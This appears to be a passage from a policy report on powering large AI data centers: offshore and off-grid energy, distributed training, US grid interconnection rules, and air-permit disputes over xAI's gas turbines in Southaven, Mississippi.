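| Waves | 3.7 GW | 2,000 to 5,500 floating units | 500 to 1,400 km² | 26 GWh per day of full calm | None |
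| LNG | 1.4 GW | 14 power vessels | 11 km² | One cargo of LNG, small batteries | 18 cargoes a year |
| Reactors | 1.1 to 1.3 GW | 16 to 18 barges | Berths in a harbor | About 0.1 GWh | Occasional refueling |

### Cost and speed against a site on land

Offshore wind on its own is not very expensive. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025) puts the global average cost of building it at $2,852 per kilowatt in 2024, compared with $691 for solar panels. At that price, the 2.2 GW wind farm would cost about $6.3 billion. But most existing offshore turbines stand on the seabed in fairly shallow water, and floating ones cost more. Cost estimates for floating wind from NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, start only in 2030, when it thinks the first gigawatt-scale projects could feasibly be built in the United States.

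Making the supply continuous costs more than generating the energy. At an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour, batteries for the five-day calm would add about $16 billion. The same is true of solar power on land. IRENA (2026) gives a worldwide average of $44 per megawatt-hour for new solar power and $78 for offshore wind. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, where conditions for solar are excellent, Newkirk and colleagues estimate $270 per megawatt-hour when panels and batteries supply almost all of a data center's power. Prices differ between countries, but most of the sixfold gap between the two solar figures is probably the cost of making the supply reliable.

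Operators can lower this cost by accepting some outages. Newkirk and colleagues modeled sites that had full power 99% of the time, and found that the extra computing gained by raising this to 99.9% was not worth the added cost anywhere they tested. At 99%, the computers could be off for 88 hours a year, which would cover most of one five-day calm. Because a training run can save its progress and resume, 99% is a more realistic target than the 99.999% that data center operators usually want.

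The cost of the floating structure is less certain. Chin and colleagues estimate $15 million to $25 million per 10 MW and call this comparable to building on land. But Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives about $12 million per megawatt on land, or $120 million per 10 MW. The offshore figure probably covers the platform and little of the electrical and cooling equipment inside it. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt data center would cost about $12 billion on land, and the chips would add about $17 billion, whether on land or offshore.

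With that much money tied up in chips, speed matters more than cheap electricity. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of computing lost during construction to the cost of energy. They assumed 24 months for an off-grid solar site, about four years for gas including the wait for turbines, and up to five years for a grid connection. By this combined cost, solar with batteries was cheapest in 85% of US locations, although it rarely has the lowest energy cost. When they assumed three years for gas, solar's share fell to about 55%.

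Chin and colleagues expect modular offshore data centers to take 6 to 12 months from contract to operation, against 18 to 36 months for large sites on land. That estimate seems to cover the data hall but not a gigawatt power plant beside it. A floating gas plant would join the same queue for turbines, which is four to seven years for new orders, and the shortage has roughly doubled the capital cost of efficient new gas plants in the United States, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. Existing power ships could shorten the wait, but supplying 1.1 GW would take many of them.

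The fastest land sites open in under two years. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or permits show that construction has begun, which leaves out any earlier planning and makes these sites look slightly faster than they are. Even so, a gigawatt of off-grid power at sea seems unlikely to be ready sooner than the same amount from solar panels and batteries in a desert.

### Spreading one training run over many small units

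If training did not need a gigawatt in one place, a developer could combine many smaller sites. The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, then the sites pool their updates before the next training step.

Epoch AI analyzed a 10 GW run to train a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange updates. That would require links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. On land, the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

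Platforms in one wind farm could probably do something similar, because they are only a few kilometres apart and short fiber cables could run beside the power cables. A hundred of Aikido's units might therefore work as one training cluster. Drifting units can connect only by satellite, which cannot carry nearly as much data as fiber. Chin and colleagues argue that training suits offshore sites because it tolerates delays of up to 100 milliseconds between machines, but for drifting units limited bandwidth is a bigger problem than delay.

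Newer methods send far less data between sites. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps, up to about 500 with little loss of quality. It then sends the changes in its parameters, which the system combines into a new shared model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes an improved version that sends the model in pieces. A central program proceeds once it has received changes from enough sites, and the slower sites catch up later. This would suit a fleet of sites that lose power when the sea is calm.

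*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Under simulated hardware failures, 88% of the machines' time remained useful, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips and 27% for one that stops whenever a chip fails.

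Training a frontier model this way would be much harder. The team could compress updates to 4 bits per parameter with almost no loss, but 2 bits ruined the result. At 4 bits, each update for a trillion-parameter model is half a terabyte, which takes about five and a half hours to upload at 200 megabits per second. The 500 training steps between updates, at five seconds each, take only about 40 minutes, so a drifting unit would spend most of its time waiting. A 70 MW barge could carry ten or more satellite terminals, which might just be enough if the satellite operator had that much capacity over one patch of ocean.

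Splitting training across more units also wastes more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites evidence that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 16 reactor barges would do as much training as a single 580 MW site, and 5,500 Ocean-4 units as much as a single site of about 190 MW. That is a long extrapolation, and the newest results are more encouraging. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that a small model trained at eight sites slightly outperformed one trained conventionally once both had seen enough data, but quality dropped slightly at 16 sites.

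Memory is another limit, because each unit has to hold the whole model. An Ocean-4 could power just under 100 chips, which together have about 18 terabytes of memory. Training a trillion-parameter model commonly takes about 16 terabytes, not counting the data passing through it, and the smaller Ocean-3 would have far less than that.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that these projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. It expects the big companies to keep building the largest single sites they can, and to link sites by fiber when one isn't enough.

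### Running models is the easier job

Inference is easier than training to spread across offshore units because each unit can answer its own users without exchanging updates with the others. A gigawatt of inference capacity can therefore be made up of many small data centers. When the wind drops in one place, the operator can send requests elsewhere. Even Ocean-3's 15 or so chips have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model for inference. Early interest in Aikido's platform has come from inference customers, and Epoch AI describes inference as naturally suited to spread-out power.

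Offshore inference could also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best, so much of the work is generating text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run used more than 800 machines scattered over the internet, and the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The generating machines can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, but they still need new copies fairly often. A satellite link of 200 megabits per second would deliver a copy of INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model in about 43 minutes. A trillion-parameter model would take 22 hours, which is probably too slow.

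If training spreads over many sites, regulators could no longer find it by looking only for the largest campuses. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider this worry overstated, because only about a dozen companies would own the data centers involved. Even a fleet of thousands of floating units would probably have a single owner, with a factory, a satellite contract and an office on land.

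## What leverage does a grid connection give regulators, and what is lost without it?

A grid connection gives authorities early notice of a big data center and lets them interrupt its power in an emergency. They are much less able to refuse it, and in most of the United States they are still writing the rules for customers this large. A campus with no grid connection avoids almost all of this oversight, although state law may still restrict who can sell it electricity.

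In the United States, the local utility owns the wires and usually sells the power. Across much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each grid operator's tariff, its rulebook of prices and conditions. State commissions regulate sales to the final customer.

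### From application to operation

A developer normally starts by applying to the local utility. Each utility in PJM's region has its own procedure, and PJM's tariff has no study rules specific to large customers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, has detailed rules, which FERC accepted in January 2026. They apply to new commercial or industrial customers of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, and 10 MW or more on lower-voltage lines. FERC has suggested the same 50 MW threshold for PJM. That would run about 17,000 chips, assuming a PUE of 1.4 and the Abilene building's ratio of chips to power, so any single site built for frontier training would be well above the threshold.

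A customer applying for a grid connection tells the utility the site's location, its peak demand and when it wants power. FERC also wants PJM to consider requiring customers to describe how the load will behave and disclose any similar requests they have pending. Developers sometimes file several requests for one project, so this disclosure would help anyone trying to count how many AI campuses are real. FERC's list does not include chips, tenants or models.

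Engineers then study how the new demand would affect the network. They check whether the lines and transformers can carry the power. For a data center, they may also run an electromagnetic transient study, which simulates how the site's electronics would react to disturbances lasting a fraction of a second. One danger is that a fault on a distant line could make a whole campus drop off the grid at once. The simulation requires a fairly detailed model of the customer's electrical equipment, so the utility learns much more about the site than the public knows.

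FERC thinks the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. The customer then gets a list of the new equipment needed, with a rough cost and construction time. In practice, the customer is rarely refused and more often has to wait for a substation and a new line to be built, which can take years.

It is unclear whether PJM could refuse a large customer. Its independent market monitor, a firm that watches the region's power market for abuses, asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse large customers it cannot serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The commission found that reliability standards require PJM to identify a shortage of generation but not to fix it, and that the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unreasonable for lacking a power to refuse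 customers. FERC stressed that it rejected the complaint because it was inadequate, and that the underlying problem was serious.

The case divided people who agreed that data centers were straining the grid. Consumer advocates from five states backed the monitor and argued that PJM's review is little more than a formality if PJM cannot refuse anyone a connection. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, opposed rationing connections and wanted PJM to add power plants faster and reward customers who agree to cut back their power use. The environmental groups Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club objected that the monitor's request was too vague and would intrude on the states' authority.

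The customer must also pay for the study. SPP charges a non-refundable $10,000 and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a transient study, and the local transmission owner can ask for $25,000 for its own work. The total, at most $335,000, may deter a speculator with no tenant, but it is trivial for a gigawatt campus that costs about $29 billion including its chips. FERC wants PJM to consider requirements that increase at each stage, such as larger financial commitments or proof of progress on the project.

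The contract turns these conditions into obligations. FERC worries that PJM may be unable to enforce operating rules unless its standard service agreements include them. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) reports that FERC also wants the contract to set a minimum payment tied to the megawatts requested, so that other customers do not pay for lines built for a data center that never connects. The utility that supplies the data center is often the one that signs for transmission service, and federal conditions then reach the data center only through its contract with that utility.

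The contract also sets how dependable the supply will be. SPP offers an interim service, for up to seven years, that delivers power only when the network has spare capacity. Developers who use it can connect sooner, but the grid operator gains the right to cut their supply routinely, not only in emergencies.

SPP's rules require large customers to have equipment that reports their demand in real time and lets the operator disconnect them remotely. A utility has a lot of leverage if it can refuse to first switch on the power until this equipment works, because by then the developer may have billions of dollars' worth of chips waiting.

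Once the site is running, SPP limits changes in its demand to 20 MW per minute unless the operator directs otherwise. A 1 GW campus would need 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. Demand from AI training changes far faster than that, so the owner would have to smooth it with batteries or software. The site must also send load forecasts and stay connected through brief disturbances. SPP requires a phasor measurement unit or similar device, which takes many readings a second and can record changes too fast for ordinary meters to capture.

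Disconnecting a site does not necessarily stop its computers. A conventional data center switches to diesel generators and can run until the fuel runs out. Stargate Abilene's own gas turbines could cover about 30% of its planned capacity, so it could keep a good part of its computing running without the grid. The remote switch is a strong control only at sites without enough of their own generation.

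### What FERC has decided so far

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their tariffs or propose changes. Its summary lists five areas for reform, including faster studies, protection against cost shifting and new services for customers willing to reduce their use. The order to PJM is the most relevant to AI, since PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers.

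The order criticizes PJM's tariff for lacking most of the controls that SPP already has, such as real-time data, limits on sudden changes in demand and remote disconnection. But these findings are preliminary, and the June orders do not change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC also did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

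PJM's most ambitious plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. In October, FERC kept two small pieces of the plan and rejected the rest, ten days after freezing PJM's emergency auction to buy more generation (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC objected that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

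Five of the six grid operators had filed proposals by November 19 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM now proposes to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is four to six times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, although the review would cover more. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer reporting of costs. FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposed tariff change, so it is unlikely to settle all of this before 2027.

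For now, SPP can require a remote switch at a large data center, but PJM has no equivalent rule in its tariff. PJM can still order utilities to cut customers off when the whole grid is at risk. The October dispute was about whether it could have new data centers cut off first.

### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act, the main federal electricity law, gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power). The states regulate retail sales, decide who may make them, and control where power plants and data centers go. In its June order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over the study of transmission service for large customers and over the cost of the resulting upgrades, because both directly affect transmission rates. It left open how much further its authority over large customers extends.

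In its October decision against PJM's plan to cut power to data centers, FERC wrote that the law leaves retail sales to the states alone, according to a passage from The Hill reprinted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Yet in June, FERC had faulted PJM for lacking a remote switch. The likely reason for the difference is that a switch to protect the wires is part of transmission service, while rationing scarce power among final customers comes too close to regulating retail sales. Each PJM state could adopt a rule that cuts data centers off first, but a developer could then look for a state without one.

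New Jersey's utility board argued in the market monitor's case that state oversight would not be enough, because one state's data centers affect prices and reliability across the region. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states think the June order did not address who pays for network upgrades. The June orders do not apply in places without a regional grid operator, including most of the Southeast. FERC has left its broader rulemaking open for possible action there, according to White & Case.

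### Texas and Ireland

Texas's main grid is mostly outside federal jurisdiction because it lies almost entirely within the state. The legislature could therefore give the grid operator, ERCOT, the kind of curtailment power that PJM failed to get. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose their backup generators and any similar request elsewhere in Texas.

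Senate Bill 6 provides for cuts in two stages. When an emergency is close and ERCOT has used nearly all its other resources, it can direct large customers with backup generators to switch to them or reduce demand. If the shortage gets bad enough for controlled blackouts, utilities can cut off large customers that connected after 2025. Those customers must have equipment that makes this possible. The law exempts some critical industrial facilities. It also lets the state utility commission refuse or attach conditions when a large new customer wants to take power directly from an existing plant on the grid.

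This is probably the strongest power in the United States to interrupt a large data center's grid supply, but it applies only when the grid is short of power, so ERCOT could not use it to stop a training run at other times. The first stage also explicitly allows the customer to keep computing on its own generators.

Ireland has gone further in making grid connection a matter of national policy. Data centers used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2024, a far higher share than in the United States. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each application partly by whether the site was in a congested area, could generate its own power and could reduce demand on request. This nearly halted new connections around Dublin. A policy adopted in December 2025 allows them again, but new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand,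 on site or nearby, and make it available to the wider electricity market.

The Irish government also anticipated that developers would try to leave the grid, and said in its 2022 policy statement on data centers that off-grid sites running mainly on fossil fuels would not be in line with national policy. Ireland thus wants large data centers to provide their own power plants but keep them connected to the grid, where they can help other users. New Hampshire and Utah have taken nearly the opposite approach.

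### What islanding removes

A power plant that feeds only the computers beside it, over wires that connect to nothing else, does not use interstate transmission or sell wholesale power on the grid, so FERC has little basis for regulating it. The utility receives no application for a connection and no live readings of the site's demand, and nobody outside the site can switch off its power.

State utility law can still be an obstacle. Many states give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, and some treat any company that sells power to an outside customer as a utility. A data center owner can usually generate power for its own use, but these laws become a problem when a separate company owns the turbines and sells the output to the data center. Many developers would prefer that arrangement because running a power plant is not their business.

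New Hampshire removed this obstacle in 2025 with House Bill 672. It exempts electricity providers with no connection to the grid from utility regulation, so the state's utility regulator does not approve their prices or require them to serve the public at large. Zoning, environmental and safety rules still apply, so a town can still object to a noisy power plant.

Utah's 2025 law, Senate Bill 132, is aimed at customers that expect to need at least 100 MW within five years. They must normally ask the incumbent utility for service first. If the two sides cannot agree, the customer can contract with a private supplier, which may build a closed system with no connection to the utility's network. Environmental and land-use laws still apply here too. Because the customer may have to approach the utility before turning to a private supplier, Utah can learn about a project that New Hampshire's utility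 regulator might never hear of.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a federal counterpart, the DATA Act, in January 2026. The bill would create a category of new, fully islanded electricity suppliers and exempt them from federal electricity regulation, but not from environmental law. Its practical effect might be modest, since FERC has little authority over an isolated plant. Developers would mainly gain certainty that regulators could not later claim jurisdiction. A federal exemption alone would not let a company sell power in a state that reserves such sales for the local utility.

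All three measures require complete separation from the grid, so a project could lose its exemption by keeping even a small backup line. Projects also still need a separate air permit for turbines or a licence for a reactor.

### Campuses that run without the grid

Very few large campuses have given up the grid completely. Vantage's gas-powered site in Virginia is the clearest example in operation. The long wait for a connection was enough to make Vantage go off-grid, so Virginia's government did not need to invite it to.

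xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis is often called off-grid, but it had a small grid supply from the start alongside its mobile gas turbines. In November 2024 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company for the region, approved a supply of 150 MW. By then the first chips had been running for months. The board could still decide whether xAI got grid power, but it had lost the chance to decide whether the site would open.

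Meta plans to spend five years off-grid in El Paso, which is long enough for several generations of AI models, so temporary off-grid operation may matter as much to anyone overseeing AI as permanent operation does. The utility must also either reserve capacity for a customer that may never connect or risk being unprepared if it does.

Some states have authority over the power plant itself, even without a grid connection. Ohio requires approval from its power siting board for plants of 50 MW or more, and a rule based on generator size is harder to avoid than one based on a grid connection. The pipeline company Williams needed the board's approval for the gas plants it is building to supply Meta's data center at New Albany.

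### Who gains when a campus leaves

Supporters of off-grid power, such as Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, argue that a fully isolated campus protects everyone else because it needs no new transmission lines, cannot cause a blackout next door, and leaves the AI company's investors with the unused power plant if the company fails. The transmission costs at stake are large. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in one Virginia-based zone, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

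This argument is strong for a campus that stays isolated but much weaker for one that keeps a grid connection for emergencies, because the grid then has to hold capacity ready for a customer that rarely pays for energy. Most operators want that backup. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to create services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. A customer can reserve a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM has no obligation to supply more, according to Mondaq. Whichever arrangement they choose, these customers must also pay for services that keep the grid stable and restart it after a blackout.

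Critics also worry about the customers who remain on the grid. A grid-connected data center helps pay for existing lines and substations. If a large one pays more than it costs to serve, other customers' bills can fall, and they lose that benefit when it leaves, but they are better off without it if it pays less. The effect depends on the contract, so FERC's proposed minimum payments matter a great deal. Even an isolated campus can affect its neighbors by competing with utilities for gas and turbines.

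### Could a grid regulator control what a data center computes?

No grid regulator appears to have made a connection depend on which AI model a customer trains or how. But some have treated customers differently because of what their computers do. In December 2022, British Columbia's government ordered an 18-month pause on new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining. Conifex, a forestry company that planned to open mining sites, challenged the order in court and lost. In 2025, the province announced that it would make the ban permanent. In Washington State, a public utility in Grant County put cryptocurrency miners in a separate class with higher rates, and federal courts rejected the miners' challenge.

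These cases show that authorities can use a connection to favor one kind of computing over another. But British Columbia was worried about using scarce electricity on an industry that created few jobs, and Grant County was worried about the financial risk of a volatile industry. Cryptocurrency mining is also easy to distinguish because bitcoin miners use specialized machines that do little else, whereas an AI campus can switch between training a model and answering customers' questions on the same chips within a day.

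A utility with fast power measurements could sometimes guess whether a data center was training a model or running inference, because training tends to produce large, synchronized swings in power, while inference follows the daily pattern of its users. Batteries would hide much of this difference. Regulators could not tell from even a perfect power record whether the model was dangerous. They would need access to the computers or to the company's records.

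FERC probably could not lawfully use grid connections to regulate AI models. Congress has given it powers only over the rates and conditions of electricity service, and it must prevent undue discrimination between customers. It can limit how fast a campus changes its demand, because the swings affect the grid whatever causes them. But if two 500 MW campuses put the same strain on the grid, FERC would struggle to justify refusing to connect one because of the model it was training.

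A state legislature or Congress has more freedom. It could require reports on large training runs as a condition of any grid connection above 50 MW, and have an agency with AI expertise check them. The utility would then only have to withhold power until the agency approved. Companies would probably challenge such a law in court. Stricter conditions would also give developers more reason to build their own power plants, unless the law applied to off-grid sites as well.

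## What can air-quality permits still control when a campus burns its own gas?

A data center that leaves the grid still needs an air permit if it burns gas on a large scale, because US air law regulates exhaust regardless of grid connection. In principle, this is one of the strongest controls left, since the developer has to describe its turbines in public, wait for approval before building, and install expensive pollution equipment. The main test so far is xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. State officials exempted it from permits, the federal government sided with the company, and xAI kept adding turbines after opponents sued. Air permitting is less consistent at sea, and it hardly applies to wind, wave or nuclear power.

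### How the Clean Air Act reaches a private power plant

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. For gas turbines, the pollutants that matter most are usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog.

In areas that officially meet air-quality limits, a gas turbine plant is generally a "major source" if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. Before construction starts, the owner must get a permit, which requires computer modeling to show that the plant will not push the local air over the limits and a chance for the public to comment. The plant must also meet emission limits based on the best available control technology, which the state determines case by case, taking cost into account.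 For large turbines, this often means selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. In areas that already exceed the air-quality limits, the thresholds can be much lower, and the owner must also secure emission cuts elsewhere.

Emission controls greatly affect how large a gas plant can be before it counts as a major source. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI estimates that 27 turbines with a combined output of 495 MW could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. The state's permit for a separate 1,200 MW plant on the same site allows 423 tons, about a tenth as much per megawatt. A plant becomes a major source at about 73 MW at the higher rate and about 700 MW at the lower rate. A gigawatt of gas power would therefore probably need the full review even with excellent controls.

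A smaller plant can avoid that review by accepting a binding emissions cap below the threshold, but it normally still needs an ordinary state permit. xAI's first Memphis site eventually got a permit with a cap of 87 tons. Regulators generally add up the emissions from everything one company runs on one site, so using hundreds of small engines does not avoid the threshold.

A separate program covers hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde, with a threshold of 10 tons a year for any one of them. Each new turbine is also subject to national emission standards. The EPA updated its NOx standards in January 2026. The new rule sets the strictest limits for large turbines that run much of the time and looser limits for temporary turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months, but it treats even the temporary ones as stationary. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power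 Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a case page by lawyers for the NAACP, the EPA has ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits before they can run.

State agencies do most of the enforcement. The EPA can also sue, order a plant to comply, or block construction, and in 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed that it can do so even when the state has issued a permit. Private citizens can sue too, unless the state or the EPA is already pursuing the violation in court. They can ask a judge to stop the pollution and impose fines, nearly all of which go to the US Treasury.

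### From three turbines to 69

On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive told Mississippi's environmental regulator by email that the company believed it could run turbines in Southaven without permits. The regulator agreed four days later. It considered the turbines "mobile" because they would stay on trailers, and temporary because each would leave within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1. They supply Colossus 2, the xAI data center about a mile away across the Tennessee border.

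xAI also applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which the state granted in March 2026 after about seven months. That permit does not cover the trailer-mounted units. The NAACP sued over those on April 14, alleging that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech had built a major source without permits or adequate controls and had broken the rules on hazardous pollutants. It pointed to concrete pads, transformers and gas lines as signs that the plant was not really mobile. The turbines weigh 200,000 pounds each, the plaintiffs allege in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

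The complaint covered 27 turbines, but the state's later inventory shows that 37 were already there. xAI added 32 more after the suit, with about 900 MW of output. The inventory is part of the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which makes it possible to reconstruct the growth of the plant:

| Date | Event | Turbines without permits | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
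| August 1, 2025 | First turbines arrive | 3 | 39 MW |
| March 11, 2026 | State permits a separate, permanent plant | 27 | 505 MW |
| April 14 | NAACP sues | 37 | 805 MW |
| May 6 | NAACP asks the judge to halt the turbines during the case | 54 | 1,275 MW |
| June 15 | Justice Department asks the judge to dismiss the case | 60 | 1,432 MW |
| July 30 | State sets removal dates | 69 | 1,702 MW |
| Early December | Most removal dates still ahead | Up to 58 | Up to 1,429 MW |

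The exemption also deprived the public of the information that a permit application would have provided. In May, the regulator told the news outlet Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to notify the agency when it added turbines (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). Opponents had to rely partly on aerial and thermal images to show which turbines were running.

The July order finally barred xAI from adding trailer-mounted turbines after July 15 and required it to report removals every two weeks. All of them must stop by July 14, 2027. But the state also agreed that xAI had not violated its permit rules, and let 13 turbines run past the original 12 months because the permanent ones were late. Those 13 and one other unit have selective catalytic reduction, but the remaining 55 do not. If xAI follows the schedule, only 11 turbines will have stopped by early December.

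### The arguments for leaving the turbines alone

xAI's best argument is about fairness. It asked the regulator whether it needed permits, was told that it did not, and built the plant on that basis. The company also says that it is replacing the temporary turbines with a permitted plant and that local air still meets federal standards, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. The NAACP disputes the point about air quality. It says monitors in the area have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years, although the county is still officially in compliance.

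Mississippi argues that the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment, Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*. The Clean Air Act does give states a lot of responsibility, and it is somewhat awkward for a private group to override a state's reading of its own plan. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Governor Tate Reeves also made an economic argument, citing a $20 billion investment and thousands of jobs.

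The federal government went further and claimed the power to end the case. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law, including the choice not to enforce it. On this view, private groups may fill gaps in enforcement but may not seek fines for the Treasury over the government's objection. The motion also cites a Pentagon official's statement that xAI's model Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that limits on its power or computing would harm military work. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the motion in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

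The dispute is about the purpose of citizen suits. The NAACP's lawyers see them as a backstop when regulators fail to act. If the government could dismiss any suit it disliked, such suits would be of little use against a project that both the state and the president wanted.

### What the judge has decided

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the EPA's administrator could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but could not end it unilaterally. A federal appeals court had already refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim asking the court to declare that the department can end the suit, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

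On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits do not take over the president's power, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but found that the state's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

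These rulings remove xAI's main excuse for operating without permits, but they do not establish that it broke the law, and the NAACP's emissions figures remain allegations. Brown had scheduled a hearing for August 24 on whether to halt the turbines during the case. In late November, Earthjustice's case page listed no ruling dated after October 30 and no order to stop the turbines.

### Why the lawsuit did not stop the computers

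To force a shutdown, plaintiffs in a citizen suit need an injunction. Before granting one, a judge must weigh the harm from pollution against the harm from a shutdown and consider the public interest. The claims about military use did not entitle the government to dismiss the case, but they could matter much more in this decision. In court papers quoted by Webull, xAI has also argued that a shutdown would significantly disrupt AI services.

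Fines are unlikely to change the company's behavior. The maximum is $124,426 per day for each violation. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for computing capacity, the 946 MW of IT load at Colossus 2 would be worth about $30 million a day. If the court counted the NAACP's three claims as three violations, the maximum fine would be about 1% of that. If it counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be $8.6 million a day, still less than a third of the computing's value.

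xAI also benefited from the timing. The permit for the permanent plant took seven months, but the first temporary turbines arrived a week after the company's email. Even if the NAACP wins, xAI will have computed at the site for well over a year, long enough to train and release several models.

Air permits can still help stop a data center. Southaven is close to the worst case, since the state and the federal government both wanted the plant to run. A less friendly state could have refused the exemption, and a less friendly EPA could have moved to block construction. But permits work best before a plant opens or when its owner breaks the rules. Once the permanent plant is running and meeting its limits, officials will have far less basis for shutting it down than they have had with the trailers.

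### Gas turbines offshore

A gas-powered data center moored close to shore would face much the same rules as one on land. New York City has long had gas turbines on barges moored in Brooklyn, and they operate under state air permits. State waters usually end three nautical miles out.

Section 328 of the Clean Air Act covers pollution from facilities on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control. Within 25 miles of a state's seaward boundary, a facility must generally meet the same requirements as one on the nearest land. Farther out, only federal requirements apply, but these still include the major-source permit. The EPA applies the rules even to wind farms, because of their construction ships and backup generators.

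A floating data center might fall outside the offshore air-quality rules for two reasons. The rules cover equipment that federal offshore-lands law regulates or authorizes, and that law is mainly about extracting oil, gas, minerals and energy. They also count a vessel as a source of emissions only in limited circumstances, such as when it is attached to the seabed to develop resources there. A wind platform with computers and gas backup would probably be covered, but a barge that burned imported liquefied natural gas and extracted nothing might not be. The question appears to be untested.

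The other gap is in the western and central Gulf of Mexico, where the Interior Department, not the EPA, regulates offshore air pollution. Its rules are for oil and gas operations and are much looser than the EPA's. They exempt an operation from further air review if its yearly NOx emissions are below 33.3 tons for every mile from shore, so one 30 miles out could emit about 1,000 tons a year without that review. It is unclear whether or how these rules would apply to a data center.

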